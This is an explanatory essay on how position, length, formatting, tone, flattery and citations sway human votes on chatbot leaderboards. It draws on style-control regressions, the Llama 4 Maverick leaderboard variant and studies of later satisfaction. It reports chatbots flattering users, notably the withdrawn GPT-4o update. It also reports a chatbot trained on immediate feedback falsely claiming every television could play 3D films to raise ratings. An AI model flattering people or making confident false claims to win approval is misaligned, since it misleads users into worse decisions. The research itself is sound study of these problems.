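### The first cup and the answer on the left

The order of the samples can also decide a close test. A taster tries the first drink with a clean palate and the second with the taste of the first still in their mouth. After a very sweet drink, a milder one may seem thin. The taster also has to remember the first drink while judging the second.

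People who can't tell the drinks apart have little to go on except the order. Suppose that in the example, the 60 percent who guess choose the first cup 60 percent of the time. If everyone gets A first, A receives 25 percentage points from the people who can tell and 36 from the guessers, and wins by 61 to 39. With a standard panel of 100, that is just enough to declare a preference. If everyone gets B first, A receives only 24 points from the guessers and loses by 49 to 51.

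The usual remedy is to serve A first to half the tasters and B first to the other half. A's average then returns to 55 percent. Balancing the order gives each drink the same benefit from being served first, though tasters may still favour the first cup.

Balancing the serving order works less well if the two drinks affect each other unequally. A strong drink might spoil the taste of a mild one that follows, while the mild drink does nothing to the strong one. The mild drink would lose votes when it came second and gain none when it came first, leaving it at a disadvantage even in a balanced test. Testers can look for this by comparing the results for the two orders. They can also wait longer between samples, or serve them on different days, though people then have to remember the first drink for longer.

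Reading order may affect a vote between two chatbot answers, even though the first leaves no aftertaste and the voter can reread it. The first answer may explain a difficult idea, so that the second is easier to follow or seems to add nothing new. A voter who sees little difference may also just press the nearest button.

Position does affect human votes, as the left-hand bias in Arena's in-chat battles shows. One way to correct the scores for it is to add a left-hand advantage, h, to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as a sports ranking allows for playing at home:

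$$P(A \text{ beats } B \text{ from the left}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A - h)/400}}$$

If equally good models win 52 percent of the time when shown on the left, the left-side advantage, h, is about 14 points. This hypothetical advantage is twice the gap between the top two models on Arena's list of 22 November 2026, so it could easily change which of them wins a particular vote.

A left-hand advantage would hardly affect models' overall scores if the site placed them at random. A model with 4,255 votes, as the leader had in the following week's published table, would typically appear about 65 more times on one side than on the other. If the left-hand advantage were 14 points, this imbalance would move the model's score by about 0.2 points, compared with a published margin of error of 10. Position becomes a serious problem only if some models appear on the left much more often than others.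 A site could cause this by accident, for example by always putting the model a person was already using on the left.

### Asking the same person again

A tester can learn how many people are guessing by giving everyone the same pair twice. In the running example, the 40 percent who can tell the samples apart should choose the same one both times. Half of the guessers will also repeat their choice by luck, so 70 percent of people will be consistent overall. If r is the share who repeat their choice, the tester can work backwards:

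$$d = 2r - 1$$

With r at 0.70, d is 0.40, so 40 percent of people can tell the drinks apart. Among them, 62.5 percent prefer A, compared with 55 percent of all tasters. The formula assumes that these people choose the same drink every time and that the others guess afresh each time. People who can taste the difference but like both drinks equally will look like guessers.

A person can also be consistent for the wrong reason, such as always picking the cup marked S or the one on the left. The tester should therefore change the labels and swap the positions before the second round. Someone who chooses by position will then switch samples, while someone who prefers the taste of A will pick A again.

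Arena's ordinary votes don't provide this check. If a user types the same question again, the site picks two new models, and even the same models would probably write different answers. The user also sees the models' names after the first vote, so a second vote on the same answers would not be blind.

A site could instead withhold the names for a small share of votes and show the same two answers again a week later, with the sides swapped. Some voters would remember what they chose, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Others might switch because they had followed the advice in the meantime and learned that it was wrong. The site would need to ask voters why they switched, because those who had no reason were probably guessing the first time.

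## What wins a single vote between chatbot answers

Sweetness can help a cola in a sip test whether or not people would enjoy a whole can. Length, headings and lists, a cheerful tone, flattery, or many links to sources might similarly help a chatbot's answer win a vote. These qualities are comparable to sweetness only if they win votes that the content alone would not have won. This is hard to measure because long answers often contain more information, and the models that write the tidiest answers may also be the most capable.

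### Adding length to the formula

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control as a first attempt to separate the effect of an answer's style from that of its content. In the post's hypothetical example, one model gives correct but terse answers, and another gives less accurate answers that are long, flowery and nicely formatted. If the second model wins, its ordinary score doesn't show how much of the win came from the writing.

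The ordinary Bradley-Terry model explains each vote by the strengths of the two models. Style control adds four differences between the two answers:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

The two betas are the models' strengths. The z terms are the differences in length, headings, lists and bold text. Each gamma is how strongly the corresponding difference sways voters, and all models share the same four gammas.

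LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total. For length, it subtracts B's tokens from A's and divides by the sum of both. A gap of 20 tokens gives a difference of 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalises the differences so that the coefficients can be compared, which usually means dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. One unit of length is then roughly the gap between the two answers in an ordinary battle.

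The computer can estimate the gammas because the length gap varies from one battle to the next. Suppose A wins 60 percent of its battles with B when A's answer is one unit longer, but 50 percent when the answers are equally long. The two models would have equal style-controlled scores, and the coefficient for length would be the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If A's answers were always one unit longer, the ordinary ranking would put A 70 points ahead.

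LMSYS ran the regression with all four differences, with formatting alone, and with length alone.

| Adjusted for | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Multiplying a coefficient by 174 converts it to leaderboard points. In the first row, one unit of extra length added 43 points, enough to give one of two otherwise equal models 56 percent of the votes. One unit of extra lists added about five points, and headings and bold text added even less. An effect as large as the one for length could reorder the top of the November 2026 list, where the first fifteen models were within 34 points of each other.

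The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once LMSYS controlled for answer length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was probably due to length.

### Five models in sixth place

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, did much better on the leaderboard in the summer of 2024 than many people expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes an attempt to find out why by reading the model's battles, particularly those against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused a few too many requests. Claude's refusals gave GPT-4o-mini a different kind of advantage than the lists did, because a user who gets no answer has a good reason to vote for the other model.

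Before the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place with at least four other models. Style control separated them.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

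GPT-4o-mini fell two places when LMSYS adjusted for length and five when it adjusted for formatting, even though length had a much larger coefficient. Each coefficient is an average over all votes, but how far a model falls depends on how unusual its answers are. A model that writes answers of ordinary length with many lists gains much more from the lists than from its length.

The drop was larger on prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, where GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. The overall leader, ChatGPT-4o-latest, stayed first under every adjustment. Style therefore helped some models much more than others, but voters also rewarded plenty that the adjustments didn't remove. The changes in rank look somewhat larger than the changes in score, because a small change in score can move models this close together several places.

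### Longer answers and longer waits

Voters on a second leaderboard also favoured longer answers. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, runs this leaderboard and describes it in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). People chat with a model in Scale AI's own application, which occasionally offers them a blind comparison between that model's next answer and a rival's. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent. These figures describe an extreme case, because 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, a much larger gap than most people would see on Arena.

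Before any adjustment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. It dropped to fourth when Scale AI adjusted for length, and stayed there when Scale AI also adjusted for formatting and waiting time. Formatting affected the rank of OpenAI's o3 more, because o3 often returned plain text. It rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone.

People also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. One possibility is that some models take longer because they do more work before answering. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from second to seventh after the adjustment for waiting time alone. If the thinking improved some of its answers, the adjustment removed votes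 it had won for better answers. Scale AI found that thinking helped mainly on difficult prompts, which were a minority, so this probably explains only part of the fall.

Arena still publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can see how much difference it makes. In August 2025, however, it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search because, it said, style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat. The size of these effects evidently depends on the task, though LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable within ordinary chat from April to July 2025.

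The same method works for anything the operators can count. When Arena began starting battles inside ordinary conversations, it found that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier answers. It added a term for that in May 2026, along with the one for the left-hand position. The advantage may come partly from a matching style, but a model might also work better with text from its own company's models.

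### The cheerful answer

In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators added tone to the regression. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues counted emojis and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each chatbot's replies on five levels from very negative to very positive. They told the model to ignore the user's messages and the subject of the conversation.

In a regression that also included length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.029, compared with −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.043 for a negative one. The coefficient for length was again much larger, at 0.238, close to its 2024 value. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, so they made practically no difference once the regression included tone.

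The effect of tone looks larger in the unadjusted results, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. But these figures also reflect every other difference between the answers. If newer models were both more cheerful and more accurate, for example, cheerful answers would win more often even if nobody cared about tone.

The sample answers that LMArena published with the study show how easily the effects of tone and correctness can be confused. In the "negative" sample, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if each of her three brothers has two sisters. The chatbot grumbles about the wording and then says seven, when the right answer is one. In the "neutral" sample, the chatbot is supposed to write a ten-word sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last, but it writes nine words of the wrong lengths. Either answer could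 easily lose to a cheerful one because it is wrong.

Very negative answers were an exception to the general pattern and beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues think this happened because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and are disappointed when it stays polite. LMArena's own sample suggests that some very negative answers may instead win because they are good, blunt corrections. In one example, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot rightly calls the question nonsense. Because the "very negative" label covers both jokes and blunt corrections, the result is weak evidence about whether people enjoy rudeness.

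Chen and colleagues planned to add the tone adjustment to every category of the leaderboard. It doesn't appear in Arena's changelog from July 2025 to late October 2026, though the operators may have added it before July 2025. Their FAQ describes only style control.

An experiment can separate tone from the other differences between models. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine they had arrived in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and needed to find their embassy on a map. Some got help from a friendly chatbot and others from a direct one, assigned at random. Both chatbots described the same route one step at a time. A third group used written instructions instead of a chatbot.

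People were significantly more satisfied with the friendly chatbot's communication, and its users also found the embassy more often than the direct chatbot's users did. This suggests that warmth didn't hurt their performance. But the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when someone seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks, so its users may have done better because of the extra help rather than the tone.

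The people with written instructions did best. Someone comparing only the two chatbots could correctly conclude that the friendly one was better and still miss that written instructions were the best way to find the embassy. An Arena vote has the same limitation, because it only compares one chatbot with another.

### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard for one of them, Maverick, which put it second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta acknowledged in a note in its launch material that the score belonged to an experimental version it had tuned for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard a few days later.

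The gap remained on Arena's list of 22 November 2026, where the downloadable Maverick ranked 260th. Hundreds of newer models had joined by then, pushing all the older ones down, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still ranked 95th.

Meta told reporters that it experimented with many custom versions and that this one, optimised for chat, also happened to do well on the leaderboard. LMArena complained that Meta should have made clearer that the version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the battles and tightened its rules for developers.

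People who read those battles noticed long, chatty answers with many emojis. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version ranked lower when they adjusted for style and tone, which suggests that these accounted for some of its success. The two ranks don't show how much of the gap was due to style, because tuning a model on people's preferences can also improve the content of its answers, and Meta didn't publish a full list of what it had changed.

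Coca-Cola also developed a recipe to win comparisons, and it sold that same recipe. The version of Llama 4 released to the public, however, was not the one that had been tested. Even an unbiased vote on the experimental model would therefore have misled a developer choosing the downloadable one.

Other developers besides Meta also tested unreleased versions. Willison quotes researchers who learned in late 2024 that some developers were privately testing several variants on the leaderboard, a practice its operators had disclosed only selectively. Arena now tells users in its FAQ that models with codenames may be unreleased variants.

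Testing many variants can raise the winner's score through luck. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a margin of error of 10 points. On average, the highest-scoring one will look about 8 points better than it is, which is more than the gap between the top two models on the November list. Collecting new votes on the winner solves this problem. Since September 2025, when Arena has tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release.

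Some variants really do appeal to voters more. If a company tests a reserved version and an enthusiastic one, and the enthusiastic one wins by 20 points, it will probably win by about 20 points in new votes too. Any bias in the votes then affects both the model the company sells and its place on the list.

### Flattery and footnotes

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is the best candidate for a quality that people enjoy but would be better off without. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common flattery is and how people respond to it. The 11 leading models in the study endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even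 when users described deceiving or harming someone.

They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict they read about, and in the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got answers that took their side, and others got answers that challenged them. People who got the flattering answers rated them as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

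Nobody in these experiments compared two answers side by side, so flattery can appeal to people even without a less flattering answer for comparison. By contrast, people valued the extra entries in Hsee's dictionary mainly when they could also see the smaller dictionary. Seeing a less flattering answer might weaken the appeal of flattery by reminding the user that the quarrel has another side, or it might strengthen it by making the flattering answer look kinder.

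Citations may win votes because they make an answer look reliable. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes from people comparing chatbots that search the web. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. They also generally preferred community sites to encyclopedias as sources.

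Checking a citation takes time, because a voter has to open the page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer, then do the same for the other model. Voters could understandably take the number of links as a rough sign of reliability instead, and they would often be right, but a developer can add links more easily than it can make an answer true.

These votes are observational, like those behind style control, so models that cite more pages may also search better or write better summaries. The comparison between supporting and unsupporting citations weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. A cleaner test would show voters the same answer with and without irrelevant links.

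### When the longer answer is better

Not every effect of style is a bias. Headings help a cook find the third step of a recipe. A longer explanation may include a case the user forgot to mention, and a kind reply may be what a frightened patient needs. LMSYS similarly says that people care about how an answer is written as well as what it contains.

Style control can't separate these benefits from padding. Suppose voters cared only about useful content, and answers one unit longer contained enough extra content to win 56 percent of the votes. The regression would still give length a coefficient of about 0.25, almost exactly what LMSYS found. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and gives the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and better. The adjustment would take away points that a model deserved for doing this well.

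The adjustment can also be too weak, because it accounts only for the features the operators measure. A model that flatters people in short, plain paragraphs keeps all the votes it wins through flattery. The style-controlled score is therefore best read as an estimate of how a model would do if its answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its rivals'. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't measure how good the model is.

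Some evidence suggests that style is the smaller part of what people value. In a draft paper on demand for language models, the economist Caoui estimates that greater intelligence accounts for 61 percent of the average user's gain from better models, and 71 percent for coding. The remaining 39 percent isn't all style, so this is no reason to think that most votes go to the better-styled answer. But when gaps at the top of a leaderboard are 7 points, style can put the wrong model first even if it decides only a small share of the votes.

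*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, provides evidence on the other side. Crowd workers, experts and language models judged answers that contained deliberate flaws, and rated those with factual errors more favourably than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This result is harder to dismiss than a correlation because the researchers introduced the errors themselves. Still, a short answer can leave out so much that one with a small factual error is more useful, and judges who missed the errors could not have marked answers down for them. The grammar comparison is more troubling, since most grammatical mistakes do the reader no harm.

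### The same vote after use

LMSYS hoped to run trials that randomly assign the length and formatting of answers. Such trials would be a clear improvement on the regression because they would show whether length itself wins votes, but they wouldn't show whether the voters were wrong. If people prefer a recipe with headings to the same recipe without them, the headings caused the preference, but they may also have made the recipe easier to cook.

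To call the effect a bias, researchers would need a later judgement that differs from the vote. As with the advice on organising a kitchen, one group could vote after reading two versions of a recipe and another after cooking from both. The versions would have the same steps, but one would be padded with encouragement and background. If the longer version won 56 percent of the votes in both groups, its length would be a real advantage to the people using it. If it won 56 percent after reading but only 50 percent after cooking, the advantage would not have lasted once people used the recipe. If it won 44 percent after cooking, the padding would have put people off when they used it.

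That experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to reliably detect a fall from 56 to 50 percent. It would also need several kinds of task, because background information that gets in the way in a recipe may be the most useful part of an answer about a medical test.

Flattery is harder to test this way. Someone who followed a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend may be just as pleased with it a month later, because the advice convinced them that they were right. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the flattered participants trusted the model more, which probably made them less likely to look for its mistakes. Researchers would have to find out what happened to the friendship, perhaps by asking the friend.

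## How chatbot votes compare with later judgements

A person sipping a cola can taste what they are judging, even though one sip may be a poor guide to the rest of the can. But someone who asks a chatbot for a tax deadline can read a clear, friendly answer and still not know whether the date is right.

Economists distinguish between experience qualities, which people discover by using a product, and credence qualities, which they may be unable to judge even afterwards. The flavour of a drink is an experience quality. Whether a car needed a new part is a credence quality for most drivers. A chatbot's answer usually has both kinds. Readers can judge its tone immediately, and a cook soon finds out whether a recipe works. But if a chatbot drafts a will, a mistake in it may go unnoticed until the person who signed it has died.

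Waiting a month to ask people about a chatbot's answer helps only if they have since learned how the advice turned out. Otherwise they are judging it on the same information they had when they first read it. A later judgement is therefore more useful for a recipe, which they can cook within the month, than for a will, which takes effect only after the person who made it dies.

Voters who can't easily check an answer may rely on things unrelated to its content. In March 2026 compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government, began storing answers to save money. When a visitor typed a question that a model had recently answered for someone else, the site randomly either generated a new answer or reused an old one. New answers appeared gradually, taking a median of 4.3 seconds, while reused ones took 0.3 seconds.

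Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found 265 stored texts that had received votes both when shown gradually and when shown all at once. Excluding ties, these texts won 57 percent of their votes when shown gradually and 29 percent when shown at once. Voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to mark the same text as incorrect when it was shown at once. Many of the questions were simple, such as the capital of France, so some voters may not have thought much about them. But the penalty for showing text at once was larger for long answers than for short ones, so careless votes on simple questions probably don't explain all of it.

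### Ratings before and after the outcome

The most direct evidence on later judgements comes from an experiment in which people rated a chatbot before and after they learned how its advice had turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave each of 200 people an imaginary shopping task, such as buying a television that can play 3D films. The participants saw three products but not their features. They could ask a shop's chatbot about the price and the feature they needed, and it gave answers the researchers had generated in advance. Participants then bought one of the products or none, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

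Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return what they had bought. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on feedback given at the end of the conversation, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after the outcome.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
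|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference of 0.05 in the first ratings could easily be due to chance. A company that looked only at those ratings would have called the two chatbots equally good. The second ratings differed by more than a point, which is far too much to be due to chance. The first chatbot's ratings also became more spread out, presumably because some of its customers had ended up with a suitable product anyway.

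In the last row, buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, and buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. In one of the paper's examples, televisions costing $1,807 and $1,475 could play 3D films, and the description of a third, at $953, didn't include this information. Buying the $1,475 set would score 1, and the $1,807 set 0.82. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that all three could play 3D films, so a simulated customer bought the cheapest, which would score −1 if the claim was false.

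Liang and colleagues give a mathematical account of why early feedback can reward such claims. In a simplified version with two outcomes, a customer leaving the conversation expects

$$V = p\,u_{\text{good}} + (1-p)\,u_{\text{bad}}$$

where p is how likely the customer thinks it is that the product is suitable, and the two u terms are the values of a suitable and an unsuitable one. If those values are 1 and −1, a customer who is 90 percent sure expects 0.8. But if only 40 percent of such purchases are suitable, they are worth −0.2 on average. The chatbot can raise p with a confident claim, but it can't change the television. Once the customer knows the truth, the claim no longer improves the rating.

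People rated the finished chatbots in this experiment, but all the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta. It simulated the customers and the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations, producing 10,000 training examples for each type of task. As one model trained on the simulated immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose while the value of its customers' decisions fell below zero.

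Liang and colleagues checked the simulated judge by having 30 people compare the same two chatbots in each of ten shopping scenarios. The judge's choice matched the majority's in all ten. This is encouraging, but a judge that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts.

The experiment is strong evidence that learning the outcome can change people's ratings, but it did not test long-term use. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, and nobody had to use the television afterwards. Participants were also told directly whether the product was suitable, while a real customer would have to discover the problem and realise that the chatbot had caused it. The researchers deliberately trained one chatbot on immediate approval, so the fall of 1.09 points isn't an estimate for chatbots in general.

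For the chatbot trained on later feedback, people who were more satisfied at first also tended to have made better decisions. The researchers found no significant relationship between the two for the other chatbot. First ratings may therefore be reasonably informative until a developer starts training a model to raise them.

### Four days of a flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem with a real product in April 2025. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had decided that the model's responses were too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

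OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and more detailed of its two reports, explains how the update came about. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says users' memory settings may have made the flattery worse in some cases.

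A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the problem didn't depend on seeing two answers together. The same was true in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and the amount people used the model suggested that users liked the update. Most of OpenAI's automated tests also had good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

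OpenAI also had experienced staff spend a good deal of time talking to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results from users. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Food companies keep trained tasters out of preference tests, but OpenAI's experts were useful because they didn't react like ordinary users. They were looking for behaviour the company didn't want, and their longer conversations gave them more time to notice it. The reports don't show whether their training or the extra time made them useful, and an ordinary user might also have felt uneasy after several hours.

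In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The admission is notable because OpenAI had the test data and made the decision.

This episode is weaker evidence that users changed their minds. OpenAI published no ratings from before and after the release, and it doesn't say whether the people who liked the update in the test later disliked it. They may have gone on liking it while other users complained. OpenAI also had reasons to withdraw the model that were unrelated to user satisfaction. According to the second report, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users may be quite content with conversations like these.

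The speed of the reversal also fits the long-term explanation only loosely. OpenAI saw the problem within about two days of completing the release, so a somewhat longer or more varied test might have caught it, as might a test of the same length that looked specifically for flattery. The company promised both kinds of change, including an extra trial phase with volunteers and sycophancy tests before each release. It also said it would hold back a model over its behaviour even if the A/B results were good.

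### Twenty conversations with a warm chatbot

A controlled trial lasting several weeks can show whether the same people's reactions change. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

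The researchers made five versions of the same language model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in its internal calculations. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, talked about its own supposed experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant. Each participant got one version at random, so nobody saw two side by side. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave only some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations.

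At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, and ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. People similarly came to like low-sugar tea more over several weeks, but here the initial favourite also lost some of its appeal.

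The warm versions never lost their lead during the trial. The formula for the two invented drinks gives a rough idea of when they might have. The initial lead is 11 points and the warm versions lose 0.36 points of it per session, so

$$n_{\text{liking}} = 1 + \frac{11}{0.36} \approx 32$$

If the ratings kept changing at the same rate, which they may well not, the two kinds of chatbot would be equally engaging at about the thirty-second session, two and a half weeks after the trial ended. Total enjoyment across all sessions would not be equal until about the sixty-second, because the cold versions would first have to make up for their earlier, lower ratings. Early votes would have picked the right winner for the whole month but greatly exaggerated its lead at the end.

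By contrast, people found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this didn't change significantly over the month. Votes on which answer people enjoyed more may therefore go out of date faster than votes on which one helped. Arena asks voters which answer best fits the user's needs, and they probably interpret that in different ways.

Kirk and colleagues also measured how attached people were to the chatbot separately from how much they liked it. Once a week, they asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended, how well the chatbot understood them and how much they relied on it.

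| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Warm versions' average lead | What happened to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 | Shrank |
| Helpful | 0.2 | No significant change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 | Grew |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Shrank |

People who used the warm versions therefore became relatively sadder about losing the chatbot while their enjoyment and sense of being understood declined. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, perhaps partly because everyone knew that daily access was about to end.

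At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent did. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once. The researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random, but the difference suggests that many of the goodbyes were more than politeness. People who used the warm versions also said they were more likely to seek companionship from AI in the future.

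Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. Warmth did not cause all of these cases, because some of these people had used the cold versions. The researchers estimate that one extra person would show the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Sorting people by whether two ratings rise or fall will also put some of them in this category by chance, because individual ratings change for many reasons.

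The most popular level of warmth was halfway between the unaltered model and the warmest version, and people found the warmest version less appealing. It isn't clear how far this applies to newer chatbots, since the researchers used a model from 2024. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat warmer than their unaltered one.

Four weeks with a warm chatbot had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People felt slightly better just after the conversations, but this benefit shrank over the month, as did the chatbot's lead in enjoyment. A developer could detect the smaller lead by asking people for ratings later, but would also have to measure their health to find out whether the conversations helped them.

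### Human support, step counts and diary entries

Using a chatbot can also change what people want next. In two experiments, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had asked for the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had wanted a person.

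In a third test, done with OpenAI, 981 people talked to a chatbot for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal problems shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The study assigned people different topics, but they could presumably still decide how much to reveal. If those who were already warming to AI revealed more, the personal conversations would not have caused the whole change.

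This study compares chatbots with people, so it doesn't show whether a popular chatbot keeps its lead over another chatbot. It does suggest why later judgements in general can be hard to interpret. If a model gets better ratings after a month, it may have served people well, or using it may have changed what they want from a conversation. Kirk and colleagues' results also allow for such a change, because the warm versions increased people's interest in AI companionship.

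Warmth had quite different effects in a small trial of exercise coaching. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 13 people use three WhatsApp chatbots based on GPT-4o over six weeks. One was instructed to avoid empathy, one showed the model's usual empathy, and one also looked for remarks such as "I could have done better" and responded as a health professional might.

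Participants had trouble telling the versions apart, and they often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. But the more empathetic versions were associated with larger average increases in step counts and a faster rise in participants' intention to follow the advice. Dropout was lowest when the most empathetic version came first.

If these results hold up, a vote between the coaches could pick the less effective one. But 13 people are too few to settle this, especially since each used several versions in turn. Someone who took up a daily walk with the first coach might keep walking with the second, which would get credit for the habit. The weather or a busy week at work could also change the step counts of a group this small.

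The coaching trial is still a reason not to assume that warmth always appeals to people at first without benefiting them later. Kirk and colleagues found that people initially preferred warm chatbots, which brought no measurable benefit to their health. In the coaching trial, people often preferred the less empathetic chatbot, though the more empathetic ones may have done them more good. Whether a quality misleads voters evidently depends on what they are using the chatbot for.

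The appeal of longer replies may not fade with use, as the appeal of a sweet drink can. In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 people used a chatbot as a diary companion for four months and rated each session from 1 to 7. After the researchers removed people who gave nearly the same rating every time or submitted dubious text, 1,270 sessions from 29 users remained. Longer replies were associated with higher satisfaction, even after the researchers accounted for how specific the replies were and whether the user was returning to an earlier topic.

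Long answers may do well on leaderboards because voters take length for effort, and those voters might tire of it in daily use. These diary users averaged about 44 sessions each and still tended to be happier with longer replies, which is evidence against the idea that length appeals only to newcomers. Their preference could still have weakened over time, because the reported result combines all four months and wouldn't necessarily show a gradual decline.

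The researchers didn't assign reply length at random, and the chatbot may have written more when users had more to say. Someone who had an interesting day might write a long entry, get a long reply and enjoy the session, but they might have enjoyed it just as much with a shorter reply. People who keep a diary also want to be heard at some length, unlike someone who asks a chatbot for a train time.

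Sumida and colleagues set out to study the chatbot's memory, which a leaderboard vote after one exchange cannot test. They randomly varied how much of the earlier conversations the chatbot could use. In separate tests, the best version answered 70 percent of questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 20 percent for the weakest. Average satisfaction was practically the same for all versions.

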